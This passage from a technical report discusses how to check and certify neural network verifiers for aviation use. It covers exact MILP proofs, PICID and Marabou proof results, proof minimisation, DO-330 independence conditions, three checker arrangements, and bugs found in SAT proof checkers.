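SCIP comes with a C++ checker for these proof files, and a second checker has a machine-checked proof of correctness. Writing and checking a proof file together take no longer than solving the problem.

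The exact mode itself costs more. Hojny and colleagues tested it on a standard collection of MILPs, with three random seeds per problem and a limit of two hours. The times are geometric means over the 153 runs that all three settings solved:

| Setting | Runs solved | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact mode | 161 | 798 s |
| Floating point, with only the features that the exact mode has | 235 | 223 s |
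| Floating point, default | 342 | 118 s |

On these runs, exact solving took 3.6 times as long as SCIP with equal features and 6.8 times as long as SCIP with its default settings. On the larger set that at least one setting solved, it took 10.8 times as long as the default. Hojny and colleagues warn that the factor varies greatly between problems. None of these results is specific to neural networks.

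Part of the slowdown comes from features that the exact mode switches off or restricts:

- It uses only one family of cutting planes (Gomory mixed-integer cuts) and one branching rule.
- It may test possible splits in floating point to choose between them, but it cannot use the results to tighten a variable's limits.
- Heuristics may suggest solutions, but they may not exclude any.
- It accepts only linear constraints, and it ignores any plugin that its developer has not marked as safe.

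The test runs had to find the exact optimum. A verifier that minimises F could save some of that time, because it can stop as soon as the lower bound is positive.

The proof starts after presolve, which leaves one important gap. SCIP runs presolve in exact fractions, which prevents rounding errors but not programming errors, and VIPR cannot record the presolve steps. A separate method can certify presolve for problems with only 0–1 variables and whole-number data, but it does not apply to a network's MILP, which has continuous variables and fractional weights. An applicant could close the gap by turning presolve off, but the search would be slower.

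Another option is to check that the problems before and after presolve are equivalent. *RPX* (Bai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that confirms that any solution of either problem can be converted into a solution of the other that is at least as good. It accepted correct certificates for 240 pairs of problems, with a median time of 0.312 seconds, and rejected all 12,544 certificates known to be invalid. An AI agent created those pairs by rewriting problems, so someone would still have to make SCIP's presolve produce such certificates.

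### Proofs for trained networks

*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) measures the cost of proofs on actual networks. PICID combines the verifier Marabou with CaDiCaL, a SAT solver (a program that decides whether a formula of true-or-false variables can be satisfied). CaDiCaL chooses which neurons to treat as on or off, and Marabou tests whether a counterexample is possible under those choices.

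When Marabou finds a contradiction, PICID identifies which assumptions the proof used. If the proof used only the assumption that neurons 3 and 7 are both on, PICID records that this combination is impossible and skips every other case that contains it. PICID writes the reasoning of both programs into one proof in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers. Carcara, an existing checker written in Rust, then checks the proof in exact arithmetic.

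These are the results for PICID's parallel version on 16 cores, with a time limit of 30 or 90 minutes depending on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | Neurons | "Verified" verdicts | Complete proofs accepted | Average solving time | Average checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 110 | 98 | 618 s | 1,014 s |
| Cersyve (control systems) | 64–198 | 10 | 6 | 158 s | 71 s |
| SafeNLP (text) | 128 | 263 | 216 | 124 s | 244 s |
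| MNIST_FC (digits) | 512–1,024 | 215 | 207 | 520 s | 263 s |

PICID's developers report that more than 99 percent of the proofs were valid, counting only those that Carcara finished checking (527 of 532). An applicant would care more about the share of all "verified" verdicts that had a complete, accepted proof, which was 88 percent (527 of 598). Marabou's preprocessing settled 54 of the others before PICID began recording a proof, and Carcara ran out of time or memory on another 12.

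The remaining five proofs show why an applicant should insist on a complete proof. Carcara rejected two that PICID had presented as complete. The other three contained "holes", which are steps that PICID marks as unproven when its own check of the multipliers fails. In one Cersyve problem, PICID returned "verified" although Marabou alone had found a violation. The hole in that proof pointed to the part of the search where the error could have occurred.

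NeuralSAT, a faster verifier that can also write proofs, verified 135 of the ACAS Xu problems in an average of 76 seconds. Its checker confirmed only 58 of them and took an average of 2,816 seconds. The checker repeatedly calls a floating-point MILP solver, so its results depend on the kind of software the applicant was trying not to trust.

Proofs for networks can also be very large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* describes a way to shrink Marabou's proofs during the search. The program works backwards from each contradiction and keeps only the lemmas used to derive it. It then removes any of those lemmas that the contradiction doesn't need. For example, if the weighted constraints add up to 0 ≤ −1, removing a lemma that contributes 0.4 of the difference leaves 0 ≤ −0.6, which is still impossible.

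Across six benchmarks, the best version of this method made proofs 37 to 82 percent smaller and cut checking time by 30 to 88 percent, but the verifier usually took 7 to 20 percent longer. For ACAS Xu, the average proof fell from about 302,000 entries to 53,000, and checking time fell from 66 seconds to 8.

Minimisation also saved memory. Without it, 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu problems exhausted the 16 GB available. Keeping only the lemmas used to derive a contradiction was enough to prevent all of these failures, and the number of properties verified rose from 82 to 107.

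### The gap in network size

The minimisation study included every competition benchmark that the proof-producing version of Marabou could reasonably handle, and its largest network had 1,750 neurons. GPUPoly has computed safely rounded bounds for a network with almost a million. The tasks differ, because GPUPoly computes its bounds once and stops without an answer if they are too loose, whereas Marabou and PICID keep splitting the problem into smaller cases. PICID also leaves out the bound propagation methods that make GPU verifiers fast, because its developers consider them harder to prove.

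A checker that recomputes bounds on a CPU could narrow this gap for small networks. For one box of an ACAS Xu problem, backward passes for the upper and lower bounds of every hidden neuron take about 2.7 million multiplications. If directed rounding quadruples the work, a processor core that performs a billion operations per second needs about 0.01 seconds per box. Checking a proof with 20,000 boxes would then take between three and four minutes.

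That is only a rough estimate, but it shows where the method stops being practical. The time per box grows with the number of neurons multiplied by the number of weights. With a thousand times as many of each, one box would take about three hours on the same core. Bounds that are faster to compute, such as those from interval arithmetic, would reduce the time, but many proofs would fail.

No certificate is available for some parts of a verifier's work, most importantly Gurobi's search. Hojny and colleagues write that floating-point MILP solvers cannot, by design, produce certificates that others can verify independently. If the evidence rests on Gurobi's finding that an MILP is infeasible, the applicant has to prove the result again by another method, such as SCIP's exact mode. The cutting planes that α,β-CROWN takes from CPLEX also lack certificates. PICID provides no proof for Marabou's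 preprocessing, and it supports only ReLU networks.

### When aviation guidance accepts a check

Checking a verifier's answers saves qualification work only if the certification authority accepts the check as independent. According to *FTP 1055 Rev 3*, from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a tool that could fail to detect an error needs no qualification if the applicant independently verifies its output, "including confirmation of the activity" that the tool automates. For a neural network verifier, that activity is showing that the network has the property, so confirming that some linear program is infeasible would not be enough.

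DO-330 discusses how to use a qualified tool to check an unqualified one in an appendix of questions and answers. Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, quotes parts of it and adds his own interpretation. Applied to a verifier, the conditions are as follows:

- The checker must cover the objective for which the applicant claims credit. It therefore has to start from the network and the property, not from a problem that the verifier has already translated.
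- The applicant must avoid a common cause, which is one fault that makes the verifier and the checker fail together. DO-330 suggests having separate people develop the checker, possibly within the same organisation, or using a different technical method.
- The two programs must not share code such as libraries. This condition is Pothon's own reading. He adds that two tools written in the same language may not count as dissimilar, because they may depend on the same interpreter or compiler.
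- A protection mechanism must prevent either program from interfering with the other or changing its output, particularly if both run on one computer.

An authority may not share Pothon's views. The Forum for Aeronautical Software discussed the subject, could not agree, and withdrew its proposed paper.

The checker then needs its own qualification level, either TQL-5 or TQL-4, by the same rule as a verifier. From TQL-4 upwards, the tools used to build it also need qualification unless someone verifies their output, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software (FAS). Testing the finished checker would largely provide that verification for the compiler. A proof assistant is harder to exempt if the applicant uses its proofs to replace reviews or tests of the checker.

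### Three ways to arrange the check

An applicant could put the checker inside the verifier's Python process, run it on a separate machine with its own code for reading the network, or run the verifier again with a different solver or on a CPU. The table compares the faults that each option would catch, provided that the checkers require a complete certificate and use directed rounding, and that the reruns change only the solver or the processor.

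| Fault | Same process | Separate machine, own reader | Another solver | CPU instead of GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding makes a bound slightly too high | Caught | Caught | Often missed | Often missed |
| CUDA repeatedly returns a wrong product | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Gurobi wrongly reports "infeasible" | Caught | Caught | Usually caught | Missed |
| A mistake in the verifier's code drops a case | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
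| The verifier misreads the network | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Someone has tampered with a Python package | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| An engineer specified the wrong property | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

#### In the same process

The simplest checker is a Python function that receives the slopes, the splits and the network from the verifier and recomputes the bounds. It catches most arithmetic errors, but it uses the network as the verifier loaded it, so if the loader has swapped two outputs, the verifier and the checker both prove a property of the wrong network.

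This arrangement also fails the protection condition. Any library in the process can write to the checker's memory, so a malicious package could change "rejected" to "accepted". A library can also interfere by accident. For example, PyTorch has a setting that makes the CPU replace extremely small numbers with zero. This setting would also apply to a checker in the same thread, and could invalidate an error analysis that assumes standard floating-point arithmetic.

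Running the checker as a separate program on the same computer, with saved files as its only input, would solve the memory problem with almost no overhead. It would not help with errors caused by a PyTorch installation or a faulty processor that both programs use.

#### On a separate machine

In the strongest arrangement, the certificate is the only thing the checker receives from the verifier's machine. The checker uses its own code to read the network and the property from the project's controlled copies. It should also print a cryptographic hash of each file with its verdict, so that a reviewer can confirm which network and property the verdict refers to.

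Writing a second reader for the ACAS Xu networks is a modest amount of work. Each network has 13,000 weights and 305 biases, and its layers contain only matrix products, additions and ReLUs. Engineers can compare every number the two readers extract.

The second reader can reveal differences that are easy to overlook. Suppose the property file gives an input an upper limit of 0.7. The nearest single-precision number is about 0.69999999, so a verifier that stores the limit this way leaves a thin strip of inputs unverified. A checker that reads 0.7 as exactly 7/10 would reject the certificate because the verifier's boxes do not cover the whole region.

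Two separately written ONNX readers can make the same mistake, because the format leaves details of some operators to other libraries' documentation and both developers might follow the same misleading page. A checker that recomputes linear bounds also relies on the same formulas as the verifier. If the formula for a ReLU's lower line were wrong, both programs would accept a false property. Developers can guard against this by proving the formulas in a proof assistant or by testing the bounds against the network's outputs.

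No method of checking can catch a property that an engineer has specified incorrectly. If the engineer writes that "clear of conflict" must never have the highest score when it should be the lowest, even a perfect check confirms the wrong statement. People who understand the aircraft still have to review the specification.

#### A rerun

A rerun needs little new software. Moving the computation to a CPU can expose a faulty GPU, a defect in CUDA or an unintended use of TF32. The CPU run still uses the verifier's own code, PyTorch's shared code and rounding to nearest, so it can repeat errors that come from them.

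Replacing Gurobi with HiGHS can expose a bug in one of the solvers, but both receive the same encoding and neuron bounds, and both use floating point with tolerances. SCIP's wrong decisions clustered on a few difficult problems, and other solvers may be wrong on the same ones. If each solver gave a false "infeasible" once in 10,000 problems, the chance that both did so on the same problem would be one in 100 million only if their errors were independent.

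Reruns also earn little formal credit. Pothon argues that two unqualified tools earn no more credit than one, because each earns none. He notes, however, that authorities have sometimes accepted two unqualified tools for simple, systematic tasks, and suggests that two dissimilar tools at TQL-5 might replace one at TQL-4. An applicant who wanted to use a proof to cancel tests could therefore propose two verifiers that share no code and qualify each at TQL-5.

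### Defects in proof checkers

A checker is much smaller than a solver, but it can have bugs too. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, November 2026) reports errors in three existing checkers. In the same study, AI agents wrote new checkers for several kinds of solver, along with machine-checked proofs that the checkers were correct. A human reviewed the specifications but not the code or the proofs. For most formats, the agents built two checkers with separate code and compared their answers with each other and with those of existing tools.

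All three faulty programs check proofs from SAT solvers, and each could accept a proof that a satisfiable formula has no solution:

| Checker | Error |
|---|---|
| lrat-check | Accepts a final step even if the facts it cites do not lead to a contradiction, or if it cites none |
| lrat-trim 0.2.0 | Accepts a proof that misuses a clause that is always true |
| drat-trim | Reads a number that starts with zero in base 8, so it treats −010 as −8 |

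The third error affects, for example, a formula that requires variable 8 to be true and variable 10 to be false. This formula has a solution. But if someone writes the second requirement as −010, drat-trim reads it as "variable 8 is false", finds a contradiction and accepts a proof that the formula has no solution.

These programs do not check neural network proofs directly, and the study did not examine Carcara or the VIPR checkers. But any checker that reads text files could make a similar mistake. Ordinary use would rarely reveal it, because most of the proofs people check are correct, so a checker's developers need to test it on many false proofs. Philipp's agents gave their two SAT proof checkers about 3,200 inputs that the checkers should reject, including proofs with deliberately altered steps, and neither accepted any.

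Philipp also found a correct proof of the wrong problem. Sundance, an SMT solver, ignored the commands in its input that remove earlier assumptions, so it reported a contradiction that depended on a removed assumption. The agents' verified checker accepted the proof because it was valid for the problem as Sundance had parsed it. A verifier that misreads a network can likewise produce a valid proof about the wrong network, so the checker has to read the network itself.

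The new checkers had weaknesses in how they reported results and read input. One early version could be changed to print "verified" for every proof it rejected and still pass formal verification, because the correctness proof did not cover the printed message. In another part of the system, two readers split the same text into different symbols, and a false result passed both checks. An independent review found this problem after the agents' own tests had missed it.

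Philipp acknowledges that nearly all the agents used the same AI model, so their mistakes may not be independent even when they worked separately. The formal proofs limit this risk for the checkers' logic, but a shared misunderstanding could still affect the specifications or unverified parsers. An applicant who used AI agents to write both a verifier and its checker would also find it difficult to show that errors in the two had no common cause.

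Proving a checker correct need not make it slow. The verified SAT proof checker was as fast as lrat-trim on one thread, and with eight threads it took 38 percent of lrat-trim's time.

### Qualifying the checker instead of the tool

Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017) compared the two approaches in a NASA study of Kind 2, a verifier that tries to prove that a model of a control system always satisfies a property. Like many neural network verifiers, Kind 2 relies on outside solvers.

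The team first prepared a qualification package for Kind 2 itself. They then had Kind 2 produce certificates and concluded that an applicant could feasibly qualify the program that checks the certificates instead of Kind 2.

In Mebsout and Tinelli's *Proof Certificates for SMT-based Model Checkers for Infinite-state Systems*, the model checker Kind 2 supplies a statement that holds for the first few steps of the system and, whenever it holds for that many steps in a row, also holds at the next. An independent SMT solver turns this argument into a detailed proof for the proof checker.

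In case Kind 2 misread its input, Mebsout and Tinelli also used two independent translations of the model and proved that both behave the same way. For a small neural network, an applicant can check that two translations match by comparing their weights and layer order, without theorem proving.

Under the second approach, a new release of Kind 2 or its solvers does not change the qualified checker. However, the team included Kind 2's developers, who could modify it to write certificates. An applicant could do the same for α,β-CROWN because its code is open, but only Gurobi's developers could do so for Gurobi.
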